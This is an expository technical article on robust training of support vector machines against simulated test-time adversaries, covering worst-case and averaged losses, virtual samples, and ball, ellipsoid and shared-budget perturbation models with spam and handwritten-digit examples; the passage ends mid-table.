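# Training support vector machines against a simulated test-time adversary

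## Support vector machines and inputs that change after training

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method that sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. It learns from labelled examples and places the boundary between the classes so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) presented an algorithm that does this for both straight and curved boundaries, and *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended it to data that no boundary separates without error. In *Support Vector Machines and Boosting*, Grosse counts SVMs among the best general-purpose learning algorithms of the years before deep learning. They also became popular in computer security, where spammers and malware writers make classification difficult by changing what they send once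 a filter starts to catch it.

One response is to simulate an adversary during training who may alter each example in some permitted way, and to look for the classifier that does best on the altered examples. The permitted changes and the mathematics differ from method to method, but the practical difficulty is much the same. Training has to work out the adversary's best move for every example and every trial setting of the classifier, so its practicality depends heavily on how quickly it can do that.

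### The classifier

An SVM works on numbers, so the first step is to turn each input into a feature vector x, a list of d numbers. For an email, each number might count the occurrences of one word, and for an image, it might give the brightness of one pixel. The length d varies widely between datasets. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) reports experiments on SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features each. A later spam experiment in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, uses emails with 206,908 features each. Each training example also has a label y, which is +1 for one class (here spam) and −1 for the other.

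A linear SVM holds one weight for each feature, in a vector w, and an offset b. It computes the score w·x + b, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and it predicts the class from the sign of the score. Take a spam message (y = +1) with four features, x = (3, 2, 1, 1), and a classifier with w = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1) and b = 0:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution to the score |
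|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 2.4 |

The score is positive, so the classifier correctly marks the message as spam. The fourth feature lowers the score slightly, as a word more common in legitimate mail would.

The margin of an example is its label times its score, y(w·x + b). It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size measures how far the score can move before the classification changes. The message above has a margin of 2.4. Many authors also use "margin" for the distance between the boundary and the nearest training point. If w is scaled so that the nearest examples on each side have a margin of 1 in the first sense, that distance is 1/‖w‖ and the gap between the classes is 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The widest gap therefore comes from the shortest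 w that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

Real data rarely allow every example such a margin, so training needs a measure of how far each one falls short. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is zero for any margin of 1 or more and grows by one for each unit of margin below that. Our message, with a margin of 2.4, has a hinge loss of 0. At a margin of 0.9 the loss would be 0.1, and at −0.5 it would be 1.5. Cortes and Vapnik point out that directly minimizing the number of training errors is in general NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. The hinge loss, by contrast, is convex (its graph never bends downwards), and since every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, the total hinge loss is never smaller than the number of errors.

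Low loss on the training data is still not enough, because a classifier can fit accidents of the sample and then do badly on new inputs. This is overfitting, and the usual remedy is a regulariser, a penalty on the size of the weights. The standard linear SVM solves

minimise over w and b:  ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where the constant C sets how much the losses matter relative to the penalty. Globerson and Roweis note that regularisation tends to spread weight more evenly over the features, so that the disappearance of any one of them does less harm. But they regard this as too generic a protection, since the penalty takes no account of how inputs in a particular task are likely to change.

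The same optimisation has a dual form. Duality replaces a minimisation with a maximisation, or the reverse, that has the same optimal value. The SVM's dual has one variable αᵢ for each training example, between 0 and C, instead of one weight for each feature, and the weights follow from w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Only examples with a margin of 1 or less can have a nonzero αᵢ at the solution. These are the support vectors, and removing the rest of the training set would not move the boundary. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) explains that the computation needed to solve the dual grows with the number of examples instead of the number of features, which is convenient when a few thousand emails have two hundred thousand features each. Robust training also applies duality to the adversary's side of the problem.

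The dual uses the training examples only through their inner products xᵢ·xⱼ, so a kernel can replace those products. A kernel is a function that returns the inner product of two inputs after a transformation φ into a larger feature space, without computing φ. A straight boundary in the larger space corresponds to a curved boundary in the original. In Cortes and Vapnik's example, a polynomial boundary of degree 4 or 5 on 200 features may require a billion-dimensional feature space, but the corresponding kernel only takes the inner product of two 200-dimensional vectors and raises the result to a power.

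### Why test inputs differ from training inputs

All of this assumes that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data, a property Biggio and colleagues call stationarity. The common practice of holding back part of the training data to estimate future accuracy relies on the same assumption.

Spam routinely changes after a filter has been trained. Some of this change is unintentional. Globerson and Roweis mention that the word "hurricane" might be highly predictive in one batch of mail and absent from the next. Spammers also change their text deliberately, for example by writing "che4p" for "cheap". Biggio and colleagues describe a longer exchange that began in 2006, when spammers moved their text into attached images to get past filters that read only text. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures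 of known spam images. Spammers then defeated both by adding random noise to the images. A designer who retrains after each new trick is always responding to the last one, so their chapter recommends simulating possible attacks before the filter goes into service.

Inputs can also change without an opponent, as when sensors fail. A camera that feeds a face recognition system may lose a few pixels, and a network of cheap sensors may lose whole units. A classifier that put heavy weight on one pixel would do much worse if that pixel failed. One could model such failures as random and train for the average case, but the true failure statistics are usually unknown. Globerson and Roweis prefer to prepare for the worst case because it needs no assumption about those statistics. This approach is somewhat pessimistic. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues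 (2008), Globerson, Roweis and two co-authors concede that spammers may not know the details of the filter, which would make them weaker than the adversary in the model. A classifier trained for that adversary is also prepared for weaker ones, provided they make only the alterations the model allows.

Test-time manipulation alters the inputs to a classifier that has already been trained. Security researchers usually call this evasion. It differs from poisoning, in which an adversary who controls some of the training data corrupts the learning itself. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that poisoning is possible against SVMs. NIST, the US standards agency, lists evasion and poisoning as separate classes of attack.

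### Training for the worst case

For each example xᵢ, the training problem must define a perturbation set S(xᵢ), which contains the altered versions the adversary may choose from. The alterations should not change the true label, which limits how large the set can sensibly be. Teo and colleagues observe that a 6 rotated too far becomes a 9, and that a couple of edits that each look harmless can turn "Viagra" into "diagram".

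The robust training problem is then

minimise over w and b:  r(w, b) + Σᵢ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·x′ + b))

where r is the regulariser, with the constant C folded into it. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, give essentially this formula as the common form of several earlier robust classifiers. The learner picks weights to make the total small, and for any weights it picks, the adversary replaces each example by the version with the highest loss.

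Because each example has a perturbation set of its own, the adversary's problem splits into one small problem per example. This is a great computational convenience, though Xu and colleagues criticise it as overly conservative, since it lets every example suffer its worst alteration at the same time. The hinge loss never falls when the margin shrinks, so the altered version with the highest loss is simply the one with the lowest margin:

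worst-case hinge loss = max(0, 1 − min over x′ in S(x) of y(w·x′ + b))

For a linear classifier, the worst-case search minimises a linear function of x′ over the perturbation set. In the running example, the adversary must lower the margin of 2.4 by more than 1.4 to cause any hinge loss, and by more than 2.4 to get the message past the filter. How hard this is depends on which changes the set allows. Removing one occurrence of the first word lowers the margin by 0.5, while adding one copy of the fourth word lowers it by 0.1. If the spammer could only add copies of the fourth word, it would need fifteen to cause any hinge loss and twenty-five to get the message past the filter.

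Putting a maximum inside a minimum preserves the convexity that makes SVMs easy to train. For a fixed altered version x′, the quantity 1 − y(w·x′ + b) is linear in w and b, and taking the larger of it and zero gives a convex function. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these functions over all x′ in the set, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. To see why, take two classifiers and the one halfway between them, and let x′ be the worst alteration for the halfway classifier. By convexity, the halfway classifier's loss on x′ is at most the average of the other two classifiers' losses on x′, and each of those is at most that classifier's worst-case loss. The same argument works at any other point between the two. Summing over examples and adding a convex regulariser preserves convexity, so every local minimum of the whole objective is a global one.

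The argument does not depend on the shape of S(x), which may be finite or infinite, smooth or made up of isolated points. Teo and colleagues prove the result for this general case. They also prove it for kernels, because a kernel SVM is still linear in its weights in the larger feature space. The argument does require a hostile opponent. If a helper chose the version with the lowest loss, the objective would be a minimum of convex functions, which in general is not convex. Globerson and Roweis point out that choosing the best features for a classifier runs into this problem.

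Convexity in w does not guarantee that the inner maximum can be computed efficiently. A solver needs the value and slope of the objective at each trial w, and to get them it must find the worst alteration there. The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues describes a case where this is hard, in which the adversary deletes the same K features from every example. The problem is still convex in w, but each choice of features affects all the hinge losses, so the adversary must maximise a sum of piecewise-linear functions instead of a single linear one. The chapter says that this "does not seem to be efficiently solvable". Trying every choice works only when there are few of them. The chapter's experiments often needed K to be at least 10, and even with the 57 features of SpamBase there are about 43 billion ways to choose 10.

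Kernels can cause a similar problem even when each example has its own adversary. The score stays linear in the weights but not in the input, so the search for the worst x′ is no longer a linear problem. For any classifier, what robust training needs from the perturbation set is, in the words of Teo and colleagues, a "computational recipe" for finding the worst case. There are several ways to supply one or to do without it:

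- Enumerate: compute the loss of every altered version and keep the highest, if the set is small.
- Average: give up the maximum and train on the mean loss over altered versions.
- Solve in closed form: use a formula for the lowest margin, which some simple sets allow.
- Dualise: turn the adversary's maximisation into a minimisation and merge it with the learner's.
- Call a search routine: run a separate procedure for the worst case whenever the solver needs it.
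- Approximate: settle for a bad alteration that may not be the worst, or for a bound on the loss.

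## Training on noisy copies of the data

The simplest way to prepare an SVM for altered inputs is to add altered copies of the training examples to the training set. Each copy, called a virtual sample, keeps the label of its original, and the training algorithm does not change. The simulated adversary makes the same alterations whatever weights the classifier has, so training needs no worst-case search, but it has to process many more examples.

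### Virtual support vectors

Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines* (1996), tried virtual samples on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A 7 that moves one pixel to the left is still a 7, so shifting an image by one pixel in each of four directions gives four safe copies. Copying the whole training set this way would produce 240,000 new images and slow training badly. They avoided most of that work by copying only the support vectors, since the other examples have no effect on the boundary. The procedure has four steps:

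1. Train an ordinary SVM on the original images.
2. Keep its support vectors and set the other images aside.
3. Shift each support vector by one pixel in each of the four directions.
4. Train a second SVM on the shifted copies.

They trained ten classifiers, one to tell each digit from the rest. The first classifier for the digit 0 had 1,206 support vectors, so the second needed only 4,824 copies. The error of the combined system on the test images fell from 1.4% to 1.0%. Errors went down for every digit except 4, where they stayed at 30. Training took about twice as long overall. The second set of classifiers also had more than twice as many support vectors, which slowed classification by about the same factor because a kernel SVM compares each new input with all of its support vectors.

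Later work extended the approach. In *Training invariant support vector machines*, DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002) reviewed the known ways of training an SVM to ignore harmless alterations, and reported the lowest test error on MNIST up to that time, with faster training than earlier SVM methods. In *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2006) trained an SVM on 8 million digit examples using a single processor.

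Copying only the support vectors is safe if examples far from the boundary still have no hinge loss after the alteration. That is plausible when the alteration shifts an image by one pixel, but less so when it deletes words. The spam message in the running example has a margin of 2.4, so it is not a support vector and the procedure would not copy it. Yet deleting its first feature lowers the margin to 0.9 and causes a hinge loss of 0.1.

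### The number of copies

Four shifts make a small perturbation set, but an adversary who may delete any 5 of the 57 features of a SpamBase email has 57!/(5! × 52!) = 4,187,106 choices. Copying all 4,601 emails in every way would produce about 19 billion examples. Some copies would be identical, because deleting a word that an email lacks changes nothing, but there would still be far too many to train on.

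A designer can draw a random sample of the copies instead. In *Regularization Through Feature Knock Out*, Wolf and Martin (2004) enlarged a training set with corrupted copies of the data. They reasoned that a learning algorithm without information about which parts of the data are reliable must produce a more robust classifier. They showed that the resulting classifiers contain redundancy. They applied the idea to gentle boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into one, not to an SVM.

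With M copies of each example, training takes roughly M times as long. In *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013) trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon book reviews, adding copies of the reviews with words randomly deleted. The test error tended to fall as M grew, and it was lowest for a method equivalent to using infinitely many copies.

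### Averaging without making the copies

As the number of random copies of an example grows, their mean loss approaches the expected loss under the noise that produced them. If this expected loss has a formula, training can minimise it directly without making copies. Van der Maaten and colleagues call this method "learning with marginalised corrupted features" (MCF). The computation it needs grows only with the number of original examples.

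For a linear SVM with Gaussian noise, such a formula exists. Let the noise n add to each feature an independent Gaussian amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Write m = 1 − y(w·x + b) for the shortfall of the original example, so that its hinge loss is max(0, m). The altered example x + n has a shortfall of m − y w·n. Since w·n is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, it is itself Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation s = σ‖w‖. An average over d noisy features therefore reduces to an average over a single standard normal variable z:

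expected hinge loss = E[max(0, m + sz)]

The maximum is above zero only when z > −m/s, so the expectation is the integral of (m + sz)φ(z) from −m/s to infinity, where φ is the standard normal density. The first term integrates to mΦ(m/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that z is below t. The second gives sφ(m/s), because the derivative of −φ(z) is zφ(z). Together,

expected hinge loss = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)

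Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, a master's thesis supervised by Globerson, derives this loss in full for classifiers without an offset. The loss is convex, never falls below the ordinary hinge loss, and approaches that loss as σ goes to 0. It also has no corner at a margin of 1, so it suits simple gradient methods. In the running example, where m is −1.4 and ‖w‖ is about 0.68, the ordinary hinge loss is 0, but the expected loss is about 0.005 for σ = 1 and 0.11 for σ = 2.

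The noise affects the loss only through σ‖w‖, so for a given margin a classifier with larger weights has a higher expected loss, and in this respect noise acts like a regulariser. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) cites an earlier result by Bishop that training with weak Gaussian noise is equivalent to a penalty on the squared length of the weights. For random deletion, the paper finds a penalty that adapts to the data.

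### Other losses and random deletion

Van der Maaten and colleagues give exact formulas for two other losses. The quadratic loss, (w·x − y)², has the expected value

(w·E[x′] − y)² + Σⱼ wⱼ² Var(x′ⱼ)

where x′ is the altered input, so the designer needs only the mean and variance of each altered feature. Gaussian noise adds the term σ²‖w‖², which is the usual squared penalty and holds exactly at any noise level. If each feature disappears with probability q, its variance is q(1 − q)xⱼ², and the penalty is largest on features that contribute a lot to the score.

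The exponential loss is exp(−y w·x). The exponential of a sum is a product, so under independent deletions the expected loss is a product too:

Πⱼ [q + (1 − q) exp(−y wⱼxⱼ)]

This replaces an average over 2ᵈ possible altered inputs with d factors. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), has no such closed form, but the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Van der Maaten and colleagues use this inequality to get an upper bound on the expected loss, and minimise that instead. Computing the slope of the exponential loss took about twice as long as in ordinary training, and computing the slope of the logistic loss took about ten times as long.

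The hinge loss under random deletion has no comparably simple formula, because its corner prevents both the expansion into mean and variance and the split into factors. Torkamani (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, approximates it. He deletes each feature with probability δ and multiplies the surviving features by 1/(1 − δ), which keeps the average input equal to the original. The score is then a sum of independent random terms, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many such terms is close to Gaussian. The formula for Gaussian noise therefore applies approximately, with

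s² = δ/(1 − δ) × Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

Torkamani proves that the resulting objective is still convex. He recommends it for data in which the average example has at least ten or so nonzero features. With fewer, the formula can be inaccurate. In the running example, which has only four, it gives an expected loss of 0.035 for δ = 1/4, whereas averaging over all 16 patterns of deletion gives 0.059. Chen and others (2014) also approximate the expected hinge loss under deletion, but Torkamani considers their method harder to optimise than his own.

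Both versions of the idea lowered test error on text. Van der Maaten and colleagues improved on standard classifiers in five of six document tasks, by as much as 22% on the Amazon reviews. The best deletion rates were surprisingly high, around 0.8. Torkamani's averaged SVM had lower error than a standard linear SVM on all nine text datasets tested. The error fell from 17.43% to 13.34% on book reviews and from 7.16% to 6.88% on one newsgroup dataset. An SVM trained on 100 explicit noisy copies beat the standard one on eight of the nine datasets but never matched the averaged version.

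These experiments used unaltered test documents, so they measure protection against overfitting more than resistance to manipulation. Van der Maaten and colleagues also deleted features at test time, the situation Globerson and Roweis had designed their worst-case method to handle, and found that classifiers trained with MCF were more robust to it. That result is more relevant here, although their work concerns features that go missing at random rather than features an opponent chooses.

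When the boundary is curved, the score is no longer linear in the input, so the reduction to a single Gaussian variable fails and the extra computation of training on copies returns. Torkamani trained kernel SVMs on explicit noisy copies of MNIST images, with ten copies of each image for the smaller training sets and three for the full set of 60,000. Random deletion lowered the error from 4.70% to 4.26% with 2,500 training images, and from 1.43% to 1.40% with all of them. He also applied his Gaussian approximation, which needs no copies, to random deletion in an approximate version of the kernel's feature space. This took less computation and was slightly more accurate on the full set, with an error of 1.37%, but is harder to interpret as a model of manipulation, since a spammer alters words and not the transformed features.

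### Average loss and worst-case loss

The mean loss over a perturbation set cannot exceed the worst loss in it, and may be much smaller. In the running example, deleting one of the four features leaves a margin of 0.9, 1.6, 2.2 or 2.5. Only the margin of 0.9 produces a hinge loss, which is 0.1. An adversary who deletes a feature at random therefore causes a mean loss of 0.025, while one who deletes the most useful feature causes a loss of 0.1.

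The difference matters mainly because the two measures can lead to different classifiers. The table shows this with two more classifiers for a message with four features.

| Contributions to the margin | Margins after each single deletion | Mean hinge loss | Worst hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.8, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.9, 1.6, 2.2, 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 2.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
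| 0.28, 0.28, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Of the last two classifiers, training for the average case selects the one that relies on a single strong feature, because a random deletion usually misses that feature, whereas training for the worst case selects the one that spreads its weight evenly. Relying on the strong feature is a mistake if spammers know which word identifies their messages as spam, because they can delete it.

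Adding more random copies still trains the SVM against the average deletion rather than the worst one. If exactly one of the 4,187,106 ways to delete five features is the worst, a random sample of 100 copies has about one chance in 42,000 of containing it. Even if it does, an ordinary SVM weights that copy's loss the same as each of the other 99. The section "A search routine inside the solver" covers a direct test of virtual samples against a worst-case search.

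### When random noise can stand in for an adversary

Averaging is best justified when the alterations really are random and their frequency is known. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) give the example of a search engine that drops a feature whenever it takes too long to compute. Engineers can measure how often each feature is missing and train with those rates. A milder example is a document whose author uses a synonym, which removes an expected word without any intent to mislead. Van der Maaten and colleagues consider random deletion much more common in practice than worst-case deletion, and they criticise worst-case methods for requiring a lot of computation and for guarding against very unlikely events.

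Torkamani extends the argument to deliberate attacks. He says that most attackers know too little about the classifier, or have too little computing power, to find the best alteration, so they make many random changes and hope that one works. Minimising the expected loss under random changes should then protect against what he calls average adversaries.

I think this is right about many attackers, but it supports averaging less than it first appears to.

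In Torkamani's experiments on linked data, even strong random attacks did a poor job of disguising an example's true class, so little extra defence may be needed against a blind attacker. But Torkamani notes in the same thesis that attackers may learn about the classifier by submitting trial inputs and studying the responses, and may eventually build a near-perfect approximation of it.

In the running example, a spammer who deletes one feature at random has a 25% chance of making the most damaging deletion, and about a 94% chance of making it at least once in ten independent attempts. The average is still the right measure of the harm if every message counts equally, but the worst case is a better guide if the spammer can see which version did best and send it to everyone.

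Livni, Crammer and Globerson (2012) studied a compromise in which the alteration is random, but the adversary can choose any noise distribution with a given variance to raise the expected loss. According to Torkamani, this again amounts to a penalty on the squared weights. Ginodi works out the Gaussian case, with a limit on the variance summed over all directions. Only noise along w changes the score, so the adversary puts all the variance there.

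With d features, concentrating the noise's variance along w makes the standard deviation of the score √d times as large as spreading it evenly would. In the running example, evenly spread noise with σ = 1 has a total variance of 4 and causes an expected loss of 0.005. Concentrating that variance along w has the same effect as σ = 2 and raises the loss to 0.11. For SpamBase's 57 features, the standard deviation would grow by a factor of about 7.5. The adversary's best choice has a closed form, so training against it takes no more computation than training with fixed Gaussian noise. In Ginodi's experiments, the resulting classifiers did as well as ordinary SVMs, and sometimes slightly better.

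## Balls, boxes and ellipsoids around each example

An adversary who knows the weights can do more damage than random noise. If the adversary can move an example anywhere within a simple shape centred on it, such as a ball or a box, a short formula gives the lowest margin in that shape. Training can use this formula instead of a search.

### A formula for the worst case

Let the adversary replace x by x + δ, where the size of δ is at most r. A norm, written ‖δ‖, measures that size. Ordinary Euclidean length is one norm, and the largest change to any single feature is another. The margin of the altered example is

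y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w·δ

and the adversary controls only the last term. The largest value that w·δ can take when ‖δ‖ is at most 1 is called the dual norm of w:

‖w‖* = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

Multiplying δ by r multiplies w·δ by r, and reversing δ changes its sign. The lowest value of y w·δ is therefore −r‖w‖*, and

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖*

The table applies the formula to the running example, in which the spam message has a margin of 2.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1.

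| Limit on the change | Adversary's best move | Dual norm of w | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most 1 | Change each feature in proportion to its weight | Length of w, 0.68 | 1.72 |
| Each feature by at most 0.5 | Change every feature by 0.5 | Sum of absolute weights, 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Changes adding up to at most 1 | Spend everything on the largest weight | Largest absolute weight, 0.5 | 1.9 |

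None of these attacks causes a hinge loss. An attack within a Euclidean ball can cause one only if the ball's radius is above 2.06, and can get the message past the filter only if the radius is above 3.54.

The term r‖w‖* is the same for every example, so the worst case for the whole training set takes only one pass over the weights, about as long as scoring a single email. But a ball includes alterations that no spammer could make, such as removing 0.74 of a word, so the formula can overstate the damage a spammer could do.

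Robust training now minimises the regulariser plus the sum of

max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + r‖w‖*)

For the box, the dual norm is a sum of absolute values, which linear constraints can express with one extra variable per feature. Training therefore remains a quadratic program (QP), as it is for an ordinary SVM. For the Euclidean ball, training becomes a second-order cone program (SOCP), a broader class of convex problem that allows constraints requiring a vector's length to be at most a linear expression.

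The same formula appears in recent work on adversarial training, which usually searches for an altered copy of each example during training. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, avoid that search with the loss max(0, 2 − margin/ζ), where ζ is a bound on how much the adversary can change the score. Since 2 − margin/ζ equals 1 − (margin − ζ)/ζ, this is the hinge loss of the worst-case margin, measured in units of ζ. Training requires only a linear program (LP) for linear classifiers and an SOCP for nonlinear ones. Bertolace and colleagues report performance comparable to leading methods on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. They also prove that, for linear classifiers with bounded inputs and weights, with high probability the error under attack exceeds the mean training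 loss by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. Learning without an adversary has the same rate, with smaller constants.

### Ellipsoids and chance constraints

A ball treats all directions alike, but some features vary more than others, and some vary together. An ellipsoid can describe this. Let x̄ be the centre, Σ a covariance matrix that sets the shape, and γ a number that sets the size. The ellipsoid contains every x with

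(x − x̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄) ≤ γ²

The substitution v = Σ^(−1/2)(x − x̄) turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius γ and turns w into Σ^(1/2)w. The formula for a Euclidean ball then gives

worst-case margin = y(w·x̄ + b) − γs, where s = ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖

If x is random with covariance Σ, then s is the standard deviation of its score. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, give each example its own centre, shape and size, and train the SVM by solving

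minimise over w, b and ξ:  ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to  yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + γᵢ‖Σᵢ^(1/2)w‖ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here ξᵢ is the worst-case hinge loss of example i. When γᵢ = 0 for every example, the formulation is the ordinary SVM. It grew out of *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data* (Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola, 2004), which derives an SOCP for normally distributed inputs.

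The later paper shows how to choose γ from a probability. Suppose the designer wants the margin to reach 1 − ξ with probability at least η, a requirement known as a chance constraint. Suppose also that only the mean and covariance of the input are known. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality says that the probability of a score falling d or more standard deviations below its mean is at most 1/(1 + d²). Setting this bound to 1 − η and solving for d gives

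γ = √(η/(1 − η))

For η = 0.9, γ is 3. If the input is known to be Gaussian, γ only needs to be 1.28, the 0.9 quantile of the standard normal distribution. The larger value is needed when the distribution is unknown, because the margin could, for example, be 3 standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.1 and a third of a standard deviation above it otherwise.

Suppose the four features in the running example vary independently with standard deviations of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Then s is 0.55, and the table shows the margin that the message reaches with probability η.

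| η | γ, any distribution | Margin | γ, Gaussian | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| 0.95 | 4.36 | 0.00 | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| 0.99 | 9.95 | −3.07 | 2.33 | 1.12 |

Requiring 99% reliability without the Gaussian assumption makes the ellipsoid so large that training treats a comfortably classified message as badly misclassified. Under the Gaussian assumption, γ becomes negative when η is below 0.5. The adversary then becomes the helper described earlier, and the problem is no longer convex.

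The probabilities apply to random variation, but a spammer does not draw alterations from a distribution with a known covariance. The geometric guarantee is the useful one against an opponent because it covers every alteration inside the ellipsoid, however it arose. The designer then has to choose γ based on what they believe the opponent can change.

Shivaswamy and colleagues tested the method on missing data. They filled in each missing feature with its expected value given the observed ones, and used the remaining covariance to set the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is flat in the directions of the observed features because those are known exactly. In one experiment, the task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. They deleted 75% of the pixels from half of the training images and from every test image, then compared the robust classifier with an ordinary SVM trained on the same filled-in images,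 averaging over ten repetitions.

The robust classifier had lower error on three measures:

- the actual error on the filled-in test images;
- the average share of each test ellipsoid's volume on the wrong side of the boundary;
- the share of test ellipsoids with any part on the wrong side.

The last measure favours a classifier trained to keep whole ellipsoids on the correct side. The improvement in actual error is more persuasive, though the missing pixels were chosen at random, not by an adversary.

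### Intervals and curved paths

Sometimes the designer knows only a range for each feature. El Ghaoui and others (2003) studied classification with such interval data. If feature j can move by up to ρⱼ in either direction, the adversary moves every feature to the end of its range that hurts most, and

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − Σⱼ ρⱼ|wⱼ|

This is the box formula with a different width for each feature. The signs of the weights identify the worst corner, so there is no need to check all 2⁵⁷ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁷) corners of a box in 57 dimensions. The section "Attack ranges and attack targets" uses intervals to limit what a spammer can change.

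Other alterations follow a curve. Rotating an image by an angle θ moves its list of pixel values along a path, and for small angles a polynomial approximates that path well:

x(θ) = p + θq + θ²u

where p is the original image and q and u are fixed vectors. Graepel and Herbrich (2004) trained SVMs on whole paths of this kind. If ξ is the worst loss along the path, then every θ must satisfy

y(w·x(θ) + b) − 1 + ξ = a₀ + a₁θ + a₂θ² ≥ 0

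with a₀ = y(w·p + b) − 1 + ξ, a₁ = y w·q and a₂ = y w·u. There are infinitely many values of θ, so this looks like infinitely many constraints. But a quadratic is never negative exactly when a₀ and a₂ are at least 0 and a₁² is at most 4a₀a₂. An equivalent condition is that the matrix

| | |
|---|---|
| a₀ | a₁/2 |
| a₁/2 | a₂ |

has no negative eigenvalue. The entries are linear in w, b and ξ, and a convex problem with matrix constraints like this one is called a semidefinite program. Higher-degree polynomials need larger matrices, and a limited range of angles needs additional ones.

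More general shapes require more computation. Shivaswamy and colleagues say that the semidefinite formulation is practical only for tens to hundreds of examples. They recommend their own SOCP for large problems with missing values, since freely available software solves it efficiently. However, a full covariance matrix for d features has d² entries, and each example may need its own matrix. A SpamBase email needs a manageable 3,249 entries, but an email with 206,908 features needs about 43 billion. Assuming that features vary independently reduces each matrix to d nonzero entries.

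For a quadratic path, the solver is the slow part. Once w is fixed, the adversary's worst angle in a range is either an endpoint or the turning point of the quadratic, so finding it takes only a few arithmetic operations. "A search routine inside the solver" describes methods that use shortcuts like this.

If a set has no convenient formula, one could draw a large ellipsoid around it, but Shivaswamy and colleagues warn that this tends to make the classifier too pessimistic. They propose sampling N random points from each set and requiring the classifier to handle all of them, so that an ordinary SVM solver can do the training. They cite a theorem that gives an N large enough that, with probability at least 1 − β, the solution fails on at most a fraction ε of the set. For 57 weights, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, N is about 2,800 points per example, or some 13 million for SpamBase. An adversary can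 still search for the remaining 10%, so sampling protects against most alterations but not necessarily the worst.

### One budget for the whole training set

So far each example has had its own ball, and the adversary could use all of them at once. Xu and colleagues consider an adversary who may alter every training example but has a single budget c for the total distance moved, so that Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. They prove that if no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every w and b

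max over δ₁, …, δₘ of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) = c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The right-hand side is the objective of an SVM whose regulariser is a norm of the weights. Training against this adversary is therefore the same as training that SVM on the unaltered data, and needs no extra computation.

The proof shows that the adversary can add at most c‖w‖* to the total loss, and that it can reach this limit. Moving example i by a distance ‖δᵢ‖ lowers its margin by at most ‖δᵢ‖ × ‖w‖*, and its hinge loss rises by no more than its margin falls. Since the distances add up to at most c, the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖*. The adversary reaches this limit by moving one example with a margin of zero or less by the full distance c. Every classifier leaves at least one such example because the data are not separable. The example already has a hinge loss, so any further fall in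 its margin adds to the loss in full.

The last step can fail when the data are separable. If every example has a margin well above 1, the adversary must use part of its budget before causing any loss, so c‖w‖* is only an upper bound on the loss it can add.

A separate budget r for each example gives a different objective, the one derived at the start of this section:

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + r‖w‖*)

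The norm is now inside the hinge, so it affects only examples with a margin below 1 + r‖w‖*. The table compares the two kinds of budget on three examples with margins of 2.4, 1.3 and −0.2, using Euclidean distance and the weights of the running example.

| Adversary's budget | Hinge losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1, shared by all three | 0, 0, 1.88 | 1.88 |
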